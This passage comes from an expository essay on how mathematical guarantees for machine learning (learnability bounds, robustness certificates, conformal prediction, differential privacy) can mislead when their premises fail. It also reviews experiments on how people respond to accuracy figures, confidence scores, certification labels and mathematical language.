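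For a learned model, the corresponding danger is distribution shift. Its possible effect on the error rate is limited by the total variation distance between the old and new data distributions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability under the two. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Since a model's error is one such event, its error rate can rise by at most this distance. If the error rate was 5% on the old data and the distance is 0.2, it can reach 25% on the new data.

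Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 patients wrong. If 200 patients it gets right leave and are replaced by 200 it gets wrong, its error rate rises from 5% to 25%. Few hospitals would see a change this bad. If the 200 who leave are chosen at random and the model errs on 20% of the newcomers, the error rate rises only to 8%. Siry, Webster and colleagues (2020), in *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity*, call this kind of worst-case bound over-pessimistic, because it allows for errors falling anywhere.

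The calculation assumes that the distance covers both the patients' measurements and their outcomes. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates a well-known bound that separates the two. The new error is at most the old error, plus the distance between the old and new measurements, plus the difference between the old and new rules that link measurements to outcomes. If a new treatment changes the outcome for 10% of patients, the limit in the example rises from 25% to 35%. A hospital can see immediately that its patients have become older, but it has to wait for outcomes to find out that the same symptoms now lead to different ones.

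Shifts of this kind are common in medicine. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that models trained on images from particular MRI scanners lose accuracy on images from other machines, and that systems for diagnosing pneumonia or retinal disease perform poorly at other hospitals. It also describes a learned drone-racing controller that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily beat the controller. No theorem caused these failures, but a learnability theorem would not have prevented them, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training data.

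### From the data to a mathematical problem

Suppose a hospital wants to give extra care to its 200 sickest patients. Its records contain no direct measure of sickness, so the builder trains a model to predict each patient's cost of care. Of the 200 sickest, 100 have good access to care and cost $10,000 each, while 100 have poor access and cost $6,000 each. Another 100 patients are less sick but have good access and cost $7,000 each. A model that predicts every cost perfectly will select both groups with good access, including the less sick patients, and miss all 100 of the sickest patients who have poor access.

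Learnability theorems measure a model's error only against recorded outcomes. A model can have zero error by this measure and still mislead its users if the records differ from what they want to know. More data would not help, because the model has already learned its target. For example, if 10% of people offend in each of two neighbourhoods, but the police catch half the offenders in one and a fifth in the other, accurate predictions of arrest will be 5% and 2%. A judge who reads these as risks of offending will think one neighbourhood is two and a half times as dangerous as the other.

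Malik (2020), in *A Hierarchy of Limitations in Machine Learning*, argues that this problem comes with quantification itself, because the analyst must work with proxies for the thing of interest. He compares the steps of an analysis to a chain of custody, in which a test result means only as much as the measurements behind it. Broderick and colleagues mention a skin cancer detection model that had learned to use surgeons' ink markings. Such a model could pass a test on new images from the same clinic, as long as the surgeons kept marking the skin.

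A limit on average error can leave a small group unprotected, even when the model is predicting the right target. If a group makes up 4% of 10,000 patients, a 5% limit on overall error allows a model to misclassify all 400 of its members and another 100 of the other 9,600, for whom it would still be about 99% accurate.

An ordinary test may not reveal this. The 1,060 fresh cases are enough to measure overall error to within 5 percentage points, but only about 42 of them will come from the group. By Hoeffding's inequality, 42 cases are enough to measure the group's error only to within 25 points. To get within 5 points for the group, the builder would need 1,060 of its members, which would take a random sample of about 26,500 patients.

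Distribution shift also does more harm when a model neglects a group. If this model moves to a hospital where the group makes up 20% of patients, its error rises from 5% to nearly 21%. If nothing else differs, the total variation distance between the two hospitals is 0.16, so the bound on the error is 5% plus 16%, or 21%, and the model almost reaches it. The worst case is more plausible when a model's errors are concentrated in one kind of patient and that kind becomes more common.

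The microcredit study had a similar problem with averages. Broderick and colleagues point out that a loan program's mean effect can be positive when only a small share of people benefit and some are harmed. If 10 households gain $1,000 each and 90 lose $50 each, the mean gain is $55 per household. A theorem that the estimate converges to the true mean would be correct, but a policymaker who wants to know whether most borrowers benefit would still get the wrong impression.

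### Checks that fail together

A common way to make an unreliable system safer is to add more checks. If three checks each miss 10% of errors, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 0.1%. If they all miss the same errors, together they still miss 10%, and the second and third checks add nothing. Out of 10,000 errors, 10 get through in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Each check's miss rate is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't tell from those rates which case applies.

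Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, measured how far AI agents, which are language models set to carry out tasks, depart from this assumption of independence. They gave pairs of agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or screening a transaction against a watchlist, and scored the results with fixed code. When both agents ran the same model, one failed 39.4% of 6,000 tasks and the other 37.2%. Independent agents with those rates would both fail on 14.6% of tasks, but these two did on 36.3%.

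The agents in this test worked in sequence, so some of the second agent's failures may have come from the first agent's bad work. But the same effect appeared when the agents never saw each other's output. Replacing one agent's model with another company's reduced the overlap significantly, though not by much in practical terms. Both agents still failed on 33.1% of tasks, compared with an expected 14.0%. Some tasks are presumably hard for any model of this kind. All the models were mid-sized, and the results may differ for the strongest systems.

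Assuming that two agents fail independently can make the estimated reliability too low or too high, depending on the design. Where both agents must succeed, multiplying their success rates gives 38%, but the actual rate was 60%, so the estimate was too low. Where the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, which is the usual reason for a second check, the assumption overstates how many it will catch.

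Bhardwaj and colleagues also examine two ways to repair the calculation. The first assumes nothing about how failures are related, which is safe but often useless. For four agents that each succeed 75% of the time, the guaranteed minimum rate at which all four succeed is zero. The second fits a statistical model of the dependence, but its estimate can converge to the wrong value. In one simulation, the true rate was 33.0% and the estimate converged to 39.2%. The lower limit computed from the fitted model should have been at or below the true rate in 95% of runs. It was there in 36% of runs with 250 tasks and only 1% with 2,000, because more data made the limit more precise and moved it closer to the wrong estimate.

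Their own certificate relies on measurements of how often agents succeed together. In one test, four agents all succeeded on 53.3% of 717 tasks. The certificate guaranteed a joint success rate of at least 24.6% using data on single agents and pairs, and at least 41.2% after they added data on groups of three. The guarantee holds only for the same mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents. They call a certificate "a number that invites over-trust" and warn that it does not survive a model upgrade.

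Switching to a better model can cancel a guarantee. Suppose two checks run on different models, each misses 10% of errors, and together they miss 2%. The operator then moves both checks to one newer model, and each now misses 8%. If both miss the same errors, the pair also misses 8%, four times as many as before. An upgrade could just as well make the pair safer, but the old guarantee gives no information either way.

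Dependence between training examples can also undermine a learnability guarantee directly, since PAC learning requires them to be independent. The hospital in the earlier calculation needed 15,330 records to come within 5 percentage points of the best rule. If those records come from about 770 patients with 20 near-identical records each, the hospital has in effect about 770 examples, and the tolerance grows from 5 points to about 22. Cross-validation, in which the builder repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, may hide the problem. If one patient's records appear in both the training and test data, the model can score well by recognizing the patient. Malik shows more generally that unmodelled dependence can make cross-validation too optimistic.

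### What a robustness certificate covers

Like the other mathematical targets, certified robustness is a precise property that users may mistake for the one they want. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable within a certain radius of the input, not that it is correct. If the model has mistaken a tumour for healthy tissue, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake for every input within that radius.

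For the noise-based method that Mohapatra and colleagues use, one standard formula for the radius is

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, p₂ is the share that get the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. In practice, the program uses cautious estimates of the two shares. The correct label appears nowhere in the formula.

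Cullen and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and gives the same label with probability 0.75. If the remaining 0.25 all goes to one other label, the formula gives every possible image a certified radius of about 0.67σ. On a test with ten equally common labels, the classifier's final answer is right 10% of the time. Nobody would deploy such a model, but a buyer who compared products only by the share of inputs they certify would rank it first.

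The radius is also hard to interpret. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know how far apart the images in a dataset are, since every other image might lie within that distance, or none might. The usual measure of distance adds up the squared changes in all the pixels and takes the square root. For a 28 by 28 pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.3 allows one pixel to change by 0.3 if the others stay the same, but if every pixel changes equally, each can change by only about 0.01. A slight difference in lighting or a small rotation could take the image outside the certified region.

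A certificate can still be useful to someone who knows all this. If sensor noise is the main worry and separate tests show that the model is accurate, the certificate completely rules out noise within the radius as a cause of failure. Mohapatra and colleagues fear premature adoption by users who also take the certificate as evidence of accuracy.

### In the algorithm

The microcredit analysis used Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that estimates a probability distribution by moving randomly among the possible values and recording each one it visits. Its averages converge to the right answer if it runs long enough, but Broderick and colleagues say there is typically no specific guarantee about what a given algorithm will achieve in a given finite time.

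Suppose two explanations of the data are equally probable, and the method has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing from one to the other at each step. In a run of 10,000 steps, there is about a 90% chance that it never crosses, in which case it will assign 100% probability to the explanation where it started. The convergence theorem is still true, and the estimate would approach 50% after many millions of steps, but the analyst stopped long before then. The results may also look steady throughout the run, so an inexperienced analyst would have little reason to continue.

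Faster methods often replace the exact problem with an easier one. Variational inference searches a set of simpler distributions for the closest match to the true one, which in practice is rarely in the set. Broderick and colleagues point out that even when the mismatch is moderate by the usual measure, the errors in the reported averages and ranges can be arbitrarily large. A proof that the method finds the best available match doesn't establish how good that match is, just as an agnostic learnability guarantee can lead to the best of a poor set of models.

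Analysts can test for such failures. In another of their projects, a forecast of the 2020 US presidential election for *The Economist*, they made up polling data from known values and checked whether the program could roughly recover those values. This tests the algorithm and the code together, but not whether real polls resemble the made-up ones. The real polls were off by about 2.5 percentage points in the national two-party vote.

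### In the code

The election forecast also contained bugs. Months before the vote, it gave Joe Biden more than a 90% chance of winning, which the team thought too confident. After checking the code and running more simulations, they found errors in the code and weaknesses in the model, and issued a correction to the forecast, which was already public. They trusted the well-tested statistical package and worried mainly about the code they had written around it to prepare data and process results.

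A subtler gap arises because proofs about neural networks usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give an example in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In single precision, a common number format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 because the format has no room for the extra 1. In double precision the answer is 1. The order of operations can also change the result, and parallel hardware may vary that order between runs. They conclude that verifying the theoretical network is a different problem from verifying the one in use.

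How much this matters depends on the size of the rounding errors. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) studies a certifier that calculates a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. Suppose the top label leads by 2 points and the lead can shrink by at most 5 points per unit of distance. Within a radius of 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 1.5 points, so the label stays the same. Rounding could break this certificate only if it reduced the lead by more than the remaining half point, and rounding errors in ordinary networks are tiny.

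Murray found false certificates in three image models, but at radii of about two millionths or less. At the standard radii, a search found none for ordinary test images on the models as normally trained. The search could have missed some, but the result suggests this gap is small for ordinary models. But after Murray altered the digit-reading model to make its rounding errors much larger, at least 24 of its 9,549 certified images had a nearby image that got a different label, even though the model's accuracy hardly changed. A certifier that assumes exact arithmetic can't distinguish the altered model from the original.

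Murray's improved method adds a limit on rounding error, and a proof-checking program has verified the theory behind it. But the certificates come from a separate Python program that nobody has formally verified.

### Whether the theorems are at fault

Theorists can reply that all of these are misreadings, since a theorem does not apply where its premises are false. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) includes this condition in its definition, guaranteeing that predictions are correct only if the learning-theoretic assumptions hold. On this view, the theorem is not to blame when a model fails under a distribution shift that the premises rule out.

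The reply is correct about the mathematics, but it answers some of the gaps better than others. Distribution shift and dependent records violate a stated premise, so a reader who compared the premises with conditions at the hospital could find the problem. When the target is wrong or a subgroup is neglected, every premise may still hold. The conclusion is then true, but it is about something other than what the user cares about. PAC theorems don't list "cost is a good measure of sickness" among their assumptions, so a careful reader could check every assumption and still miss the problem.

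The reply also does not answer the worry about overtrust, which is about readers. Cullen and colleagues consider two versions of the reply. The first is that a certificate improves security even if it does not make a system completely secure. They accept this, but think that marketing a certificate as definitive proof may lead users to neglect other safeguards. The second is that researchers are writing for technical users for now, and can make the methods easier to use later. They respond that nontechnical people who depend on these systems may overestimate what a certificate means unless its limits are stated with it. This is a prediction, and they call for research into how presenting certificates in different ways affects users' expectations.

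### Which premises a non-specialist can check

A doctor or manager could ask about many of these gaps without knowing any learning theory, though the answers would not settle everything.

| Gap | What a non-specialist can ask | What remains hard to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | Which hospitals, machines and years did the data come from? | The distance between the old and new data |
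| Subgroups | How many patients like mine were in the test, and how often was the model wrong about them? | Errors in groups that nobody recorded |
| Wrong target | Which recorded outcome does the model predict? | How closely that outcome follows the real goal |
| Dependence | Do the checks use the same model? Do several records come from one patient? | How often the checks fail together, unless someone has run them on the same cases |
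| Robustness certificate | What changes does it cover, and how accurate is the model? | Whether the computed radius is right |
| Algorithm | Did runs from different starting points agree? | Whether all of them stopped too early |
| Code | Is this the same version that the builder tested? | The effects of rounding and undiscovered bugs |

The question about the target may be the most valuable, because a doctor can often judge the answer better than a mathematician can. Someone who works on a ward knows that the patients who cost the most to treat are not always the sickest. Answering questions about versions and machines requires only an honest seller and some record-keeping.

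Even specialists cannot check some other premises. Some learning methods are efficient only if the measurements follow a known pattern, such as a bell curve. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), no test can establish that an arbitrary distribution is close to a bell curve in total variation distance. Testable learning avoids this problem by not checking the premise directly. The method either finds a good model or reports that the premise has failed, and it must find a good model when the premise is true.

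Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, extend the idea to a model's new setting. Their method takes labelled cases from the old setting and unlabelled cases from the new one. One version compares the averages of the measurements and of their products across the two settings, and rejects the new setting if they differ too much. If the method accepts, the model's error in the new setting is low with high probability. A method that rejected everything would also be safe, so the definition requires the method to accept, with high probability, when the measurements have the same distribution in both settings. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a related approach in which the model may decline to answer on individual cases that look unlike its training data.

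A hospital could in principle run such a test without understanding the proof, and a "reject" would be easy to act on. But the efficient versions work for simple kinds of model and for training data with a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve, which hospital records may not have. Without outcomes for new patients, the tests also can't detect a change in how measurements relate to outcomes. Klivans and colleagues show that the guaranteed error must grow with the lowest combined error that any single rule achieves across the old and new settings. If the best rule is wrong on 3% of old patients and 12% of new ones, the combined error is 15%. To find out whether the combined error is that high, the hospital needs outcomes for some of its own patients, and it could use those to test the model directly.

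## How people respond to claims of accuracy, certification and proof

A doctor who cannot check a theorem's premises still has to decide how far to follow the model. Researchers have run many experiments on decisions like this, but they nearly always test assurances other than theorems, such as accuracy figures, labels or equations. Some researchers ask people how much they trust a model, and others count how often people follow it. A higher count does not show overreliance unless the researcher looks separately at the cases where the model is wrong.

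### Stated accuracy

Like a guarantee, an accuracy figure leads people to expect a certain performance on new cases, but it comes from a test rather than a proof. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,994 online workers to predict whether one person would want to see the other again after each of 40 real speed dates. Participants read about each pair, made a prediction, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Some were told nothing about the model's accuracy, while others read that it had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data. The model's predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behaviour came from the stated figure.

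Participants followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95%. Stated accuracies of 60% and 70% made little difference compared with stating none. After 20 dates, each participant saw their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated accuracy still mattered after that, but much less. The table shows how much of the variation between participants the stated accuracy explains (eta squared). Switching means changing a prediction to match the model after first disagreeing with it.

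| Measure | Before seeing the model's record | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement with the model | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Switching to the model's answer | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Self-reported trust | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These effects are small even in the first column. A bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference, although Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes, such as a doctor's life-or-death decisions, might have an effect.

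Two further experiments varied the model's record that people saw at the halfway point. In the first, with 757 new participants and a stated accuracy of either 60% or 90%, the higher figure still raised reliance after a perfect record but had no detectable effect after a record of 55%. The second had 1,042 new participants and a wider gap between the stated figures, 50% or 90%, and the claim affected reliance even after a record of 55%. Seeing a model perform poorly therefore reduces the effect of a high accuracy claim, but may not eliminate it.

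The design is close to what a test of guarantees would need, because only the assurance varies. However, the study measured trust and reliance, and relying more on the model was not necessarily a mistake. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) points out that participants who read a stated accuracy of 90% or 95% still agreed with the model only about 80% of the time. That is too little if the model really is right 95% of the time.

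He and colleagues suspected that people don't grasp what an accuracy figure means, so they tried explaining it. They asked 281 people to judge ten loan applications with a system's advice. One group saw only the advice, another also read that the system was 75% accurate, and a third read both that figure and an analogy comparing it to the punctuality of trains, the reliability of weather forecasts or the efficacy of a vaccine. Neither the figure nor the analogies significantly changed how often people followed the system or how much they said they trusted it. Participants judged 54% of applications correctly with the advice alone, 55% with the figure and 48% with an analogy. The drop with an analogy was statistically significant, and He and colleagues could not fully explain it. In a second study, 248 people each saw analogies from several domains, which did not help either.

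The system was right about seven of the ten applications, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 70%. About half of the participants' mistakes came from accepting wrong advice and half from rejecting right advice. Since only three recommendations were wrong, participants must have accepted roughly four-fifths of the wrong advice and only two-thirds of the right advice. They relied on the system both too much and too little, and a single figure for its overall accuracy could hardly correct both problems. He and colleagues think that people overestimated their own skill at the task. The null result also fits the earlier experiment reasonably well, because 75% is close to the figures that made no difference there.

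In *Beyond Predictions*, an experiment by Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), 272 participants predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year and found out after each prediction whether they were right. Those who saw a model's predictions and read that it was right 80% of the time had about 31% higher odds of following it than those who saw only the predictions. The odds rose by about a third both when the model was right and when it was wrong, though the estimate for wrong predictions is uncertain enough that chance could explain it. Average scores were similar, at 79.6% with the accuracy figure and 79.0% without it.

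A learnability guarantee is also a single statement about average performance, so if it increases people's reliance on a model at all, it probably does so for both good and bad recommendations.

Yin and colleagues describe an experiment by Kennedy and colleagues in which people chose between pairs of models for predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Their choices depended mostly on the size of the training set, the source of the algorithm and the stated accuracy, and less often on how relevant the training data were. The main premise of a learnability theorem is roughly that the training data are relevant, so a buyer who chose this way would tend to overlook the fact that determines whether the theorem applies.

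### What people rely on without a figure

Seeing the model's record weakened the effect of stated accuracy, but in many settings people don't see one for years, if ever. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) give the example of college admissions, where nobody finds out how the rejected students would have done. They studied what people rely on in such cases.

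In one experiment, 301 people predicted the outcomes of speed dates and were shown a model's predictions. On 20 dates that most people felt confident about, one model matched the majority's prediction every time, another matched it on 70% of dates and a third on 40%. All three were right 70% of the time. Participants then moved on to ten harder dates, for which every model gave the same predictions. People whose model had agreed with them the most were more likely to switch to its answer than people whose model had agreed the least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought their model was more accurate, more competent and easier to understand. They relied on it more even on dates where it was wrong.

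Lu and Yin told another 466 people the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 dates, which was either 50% or 80%. People's reliance on the model then depended on that figure, and their earlier agreement with the model no longer had a detectable effect.

Without a performance figure, people favour models that share their opinions, including their mistakes, so withholding assurances doesn't leave them appropriately cautious. A doctor who is told nothing about a model's performance may overtrust it because it agrees with their hunches, and a sound guarantee could give them a better basis for trust. The experiment also suggests that a misleading guarantee would do the most damage when people have no performance figures to weigh against it.

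### Confidence scores

A confidence score estimates how likely a model's prediction is to be right in a particular case, and it can help people in a way that an overall accuracy figure cannot. In the income experiment, people who saw a confidence score with each prediction got 82.5% right, compared with 78.0% for people working without the model. They would have got 80% right by always following the model.

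The confidence scores sometimes misled participants. Behzad and colleagues chose the 40 cases so that the model was wrong on eight, and its confidence was misleadingly high on four of those. Participants who saw the scores were more likely than the advice-only group to follow the overconfident mistakes, but less likely to follow the mistakes on which the model was unsure. They did better overall because the scores were generally informative.

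In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI system. The advice was right half the time, while people working alone in a pilot study were right about 26% of the time. Participants answered each puzzle, then saw the advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could revise their answer. On some puzzles the confidence was well calibrated (high for right advice and low for wrong advice), and on others it was reversed. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when confidence was well calibrated and by only 2 when it was reversed.

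The study's index of automation bias compares how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice with how often they kept it. The index was 0.14 when the wrong advice came with low confidence (very roughly, one person gave up a right answer for every seven who kept it) and 0.46 when it came with high confidence (about one for every two). When right advice came with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer tended to stick to it.

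Participants didn't know which labels were miscalibrated, so the main finding is that people follow confident advice, which helps them when the confidence is deserved. They also rated highly confident advice as the most useful. The size of the effect is uncertain because everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the puzzles may explain some of the difference. Fregosi and colleagues also mention a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou in which an AI that exaggerated its confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. If people give good advice too little weight, even an unjustified boost to their trust can improve their decisions.

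### Labels and expressions of certainty

A certification label indicates that somebody has checked a system against a standard, and it may not include a number. For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and then surveyed 302, a sample chosen to match the census. Labels increased people's stated trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them, more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. In the interviews, labels eased worries about privacy and data protection more than doubts about model performance.

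Survey participants considered imagined uses of AI and didn't have to accept or reject any recommendations, so the survey is evidence that labels raise trust, but it can't show whether the extra trust was excessive. An auditor can inspect the data and the system in use before granting a label, whereas the premises of a theorem are only assumed to hold. If people respond to "provably accurate" as they do to a label, they may believe that someone has inspected the system when nobody has.

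The word "guaranteed" also expresses certainty, which seems to make experts slightly more persuasive. FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a 2024 attempt by Løhre and colleagues to replicate an earlier persuasion study. Expressing certainty increased expert sources' persuasiveness by 0.28 standard deviations, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about half a standard deviation. For sources without expertise, the effect was 0.10 and could have been due to chance. The earlier study's main hypothesis, about a mismatch between a source's expertise and its certainty, failed to replicate. The sources in the study were human. Most people presumably treat a theorem as an expert source too, but that is a guess.

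### Mathematical language

Critics of unnecessary mathematics most often cite an experiment in *The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012). Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into the social sciences, and thought that people there were too much in awe of mathematics. He asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the quality of two research abstracts from 0 to 100, one on food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects finding a job. To one of the abstracts, chosen at random, he added a sentence presenting a mathematical model of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The added sentence made no sense in either abstract.

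The added sentence raised an abstract's rating by 4.7 points on average, or about 0.22 standard deviations. The effect was absent among people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology. This difference is relevant to the role of expertise, but it should be interpreted with care because the groups were small. Having read a lot of research did not protect people, since the effect was at least as large among those who had read more than 100 papers as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

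Eriksson did not test an equally irrelevant sentence in plain words, so some readers may have responded to being told that the researchers had built a model, rather than to the equation itself. Participants also only rated abstracts and made no decisions that a higher rating could have made worse. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment directly.

Evidence on whether scientific-looking details make claims more persuasive is mixed. In a 2014 study by Tal and Wansink, people expected a drug to work for almost six hours if its description included a chemical formula, and for less than four if it did not, according to Discover's *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*. The study also reported that a trivial bar chart made people more likely to believe that a drug worked. Dragicevic and Jansen (2017), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, tried to reproduce the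 chart result in four experiments with 623 people in total, and could not. Text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. They did not repeat the formula experiment, so that result has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

Dragicevic and Jansen also noted that a chart may strengthen people's belief in a drug because charts impress them, or because it helps them see how large the drug's effect was. Their data suggest a small gain in understanding. Similarly, a person who trusts a model more after reading about a theorem may have learned something true from it, so any study of guarantees has to test what people understood as well as what they believe.

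The largest recent study in this area is Cruz and Lombrozo's *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025), which reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. Some of the explanations were circular, such as the statement that candy gives off light when crushed because crushing it can produce light. Adding a phrase about colliding "charged leptons" raised the average satisfaction rating for this kind of explanation from about 2.8 to 3.5. Adding jargon to a complete explanation, which set out each step from cause to effect, made it harder to understand and had no detectable effect on how satisfying people found it.

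Cruz and Lombrozo think people notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the jargon fills it. Invented words such as "dryholysis" worked too, so participants can't have been learning anything from them. The effect shrank after people tried to answer a follow-up question or write their own explanation.

If proofs work the same way, the word "provably" will impress people most when there is little other evidence. Suppose a seller says only that a model did well at one hospital and will do well at the buyer's. The buyer may notice that the first claim doesn't establish the second. Mentioning a theorem seems to supply the missing support, although the theorem merely assumes that the two hospitals are alike. If the seller also shows good results from a test at the buyer's own hospital, the buyer no longer needs the theorem to connect the two claims. Nobody has tested this prediction,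 but it is more specific than the general idea that mathematics inspires awe.

Machine-learning researchers usually call mathematics that impresses more than it clarifies "mathiness". Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, took the word from the economist Paul Romer, who used it for writing that mixes words and symbols without linking them tightly. In such writing, a vague definition can hide a problem in the theory, and apparent technical depth can make a weak argument seem stronger. One form is the spurious theorem, which lends authority to a paper's experiments without supporting its main claims. The paper includes an example from Steinhardt's own work. Lipton recalls that early in his doctorate, an experienced colleague advised him to add equations to a paper because they tend to convince reviewers.

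Their most prominent example is the convergence theorem in the paper that introduced Adam, a procedure for training neural networks. The theorem covered convex problems, which are much simpler than the problems Adam was meant for. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, but Adam remained one of the most widely used training procedures. This suggests that most people trusted it mainly because it worked well in practice, rather than because of the theorem.

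Lipton and Steinhardt also warn about the word "generalization". In technical use, it means that a model does as well on test data as on training data from the same source. In ordinary use, it can mean that a result carries over to a different population. They argue that confusing the two leads people to overestimate what current systems can do. The term "generalization guarantee" invites this confusion. Their essay is a critique from within the field. They chose the examples themselves and did not measure how common the problem is or how it affects readers.

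### Real guarantees shown to people

Experiments have presented ordinary people with two kinds of mathematical guarantee. One is conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers for each case. Suppose a hospital wants its sets to contain the right diagnosis for 90% of patients. It takes 99 past patients whose records played no part in training and scores how badly the model's output fits each patient's true diagnosis. The 90th smallest score becomes the cutoff. For a new patient, the set consists of every diagnosis that scores at or below the cutoff. If the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99, the score for the true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so, ties aside, the set has a 90% chance of containing that diagnosis.

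The 90% guarantee holds however bad the model is, because a bad model produces larger prediction sets. But the 90% is an average, so it could mean 95% for the nine-tenths of patients who are easy to diagnose and only 45% for the rest.

In a randomized trial of classification tasks, Cresswell and colleagues found that people who saw conformal sets made more correct decisions than those who saw sets of a fixed size (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). This is good evidence that conformal sets are useful, but it doesn't show the effect of a guarantee, because both kinds of set had the same guaranteed rate. Conformal sets are short when the model is sure and long when it is not, so their length works rather like a confidence score.

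In later trials, the benefit depended on the task. Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024), had 600 people label images. On easy images, people with conformal sets did no better than people who saw only the model's top answer, and sometimes did worse. The sets helped most with images unlike those the model had learned from, especially when the sets were small, even though the theorem does not guarantee the stated rate for such images.

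In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared two rules in a study of 2,751 people. One rule required people to choose an answer from a model's prediction set, and the other also let them choose an answer outside it. The stricter rule made people rely more on the model and led to better decisions, because people who overruled the sets were wrong too often. But a doctor under that rule would always make a mistake when the set omitted the right diagnosis, and this could happen more often if the hospital's patients changed.

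Another trial found that a stronger guarantee can lead to worse results. Conformal sets can contain the truth at different rates for different groups of people, and one remedy is to guarantee every group the same rate. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, a later paper by Cresswell and colleagues, found that giving people conformal sets could benefit some groups more than others, and that guaranteeing equal rates made the disparity larger. A group whose cases are harder to predict needs longer sets to reach the same rate, and longer sets are less useful to the person deciding. Making the sets about equally long for each group worked better.

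The other guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published result of an analysis. A parameter called ε, unrelated to the ε of PAC learning, sets the limit. If ε is 0.1, one person's data can change the probability by a factor of at most about 1.1. If ε is 5, the factor can be as high as 148. Both systems count as differentially private, so a person who hears only that phrase can't tell how much protection they would get.

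Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles, in *"I need a better description"* (2021), surveyed 2,424 people to find out what they expect from differential privacy. People cared about the kinds of leak it protects against, and were more willing to share information when such leaks were less likely. But organisations' public descriptions of it set people's expectations haphazardly, and could mislead them about what a particular system protected. A description might be accurate for one way of using differential privacy and wrong for another.

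This is the closest existing evidence for the claim that a guarantee's premises don't reach users. The guarantee is a real theorem, the readers are ordinary people, and short descriptions led some of them to expect protection they might not get. But the outcomes were expectations and willingness to share data, and deciding whether to share data is different from deciding whether to accept a diagnosis. One difference is that a patient who follows a model's advice may eventually find out that it was wrong, while someone whose data leaks may never know.

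People can also adjust their trust to a guarantee's strength if someone explains it. *What Are the Chances?* (Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues, 2023) tested ways of explaining the privacy parameter ε to 963 people. Explanations in terms of odds helped people understand the risk better than standard descriptions that leave ε out. People who learned about ε were more willing to share their data than those who read a standard description, but their willingness fell as the protection became weaker.

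### The missing experiment

Searches have found no study that directly tests how people respond to a learnability guarantee, a proof or a formal verification. The trials of conformal sets are closest in subject, but they varied the form of the output. The study by Yin and colleagues is closest in method, and a researcher could adapt its design by replacing the accuracy figure with a statement about a theorem.

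The theorem could be a real one, which would avoid having to deceive anyone. A researcher could train a rule like the hospital's in the earlier example, with the same guarantee of being within 5 percentage points of the best, and give four groups different descriptions of it:

| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Test result | The model was right on 80% of 1,000 earlier cases |
| Assurance in words | The test result, and a sentence saying that its developers are confident it will do well on new cases |
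| Proof | The test result, and a sentence saying that a theorem guarantees it is close to the best model of its kind |
| Proof with premises | The proof statement, and a warning that it applies only if new cases come from the same source as the old ones |

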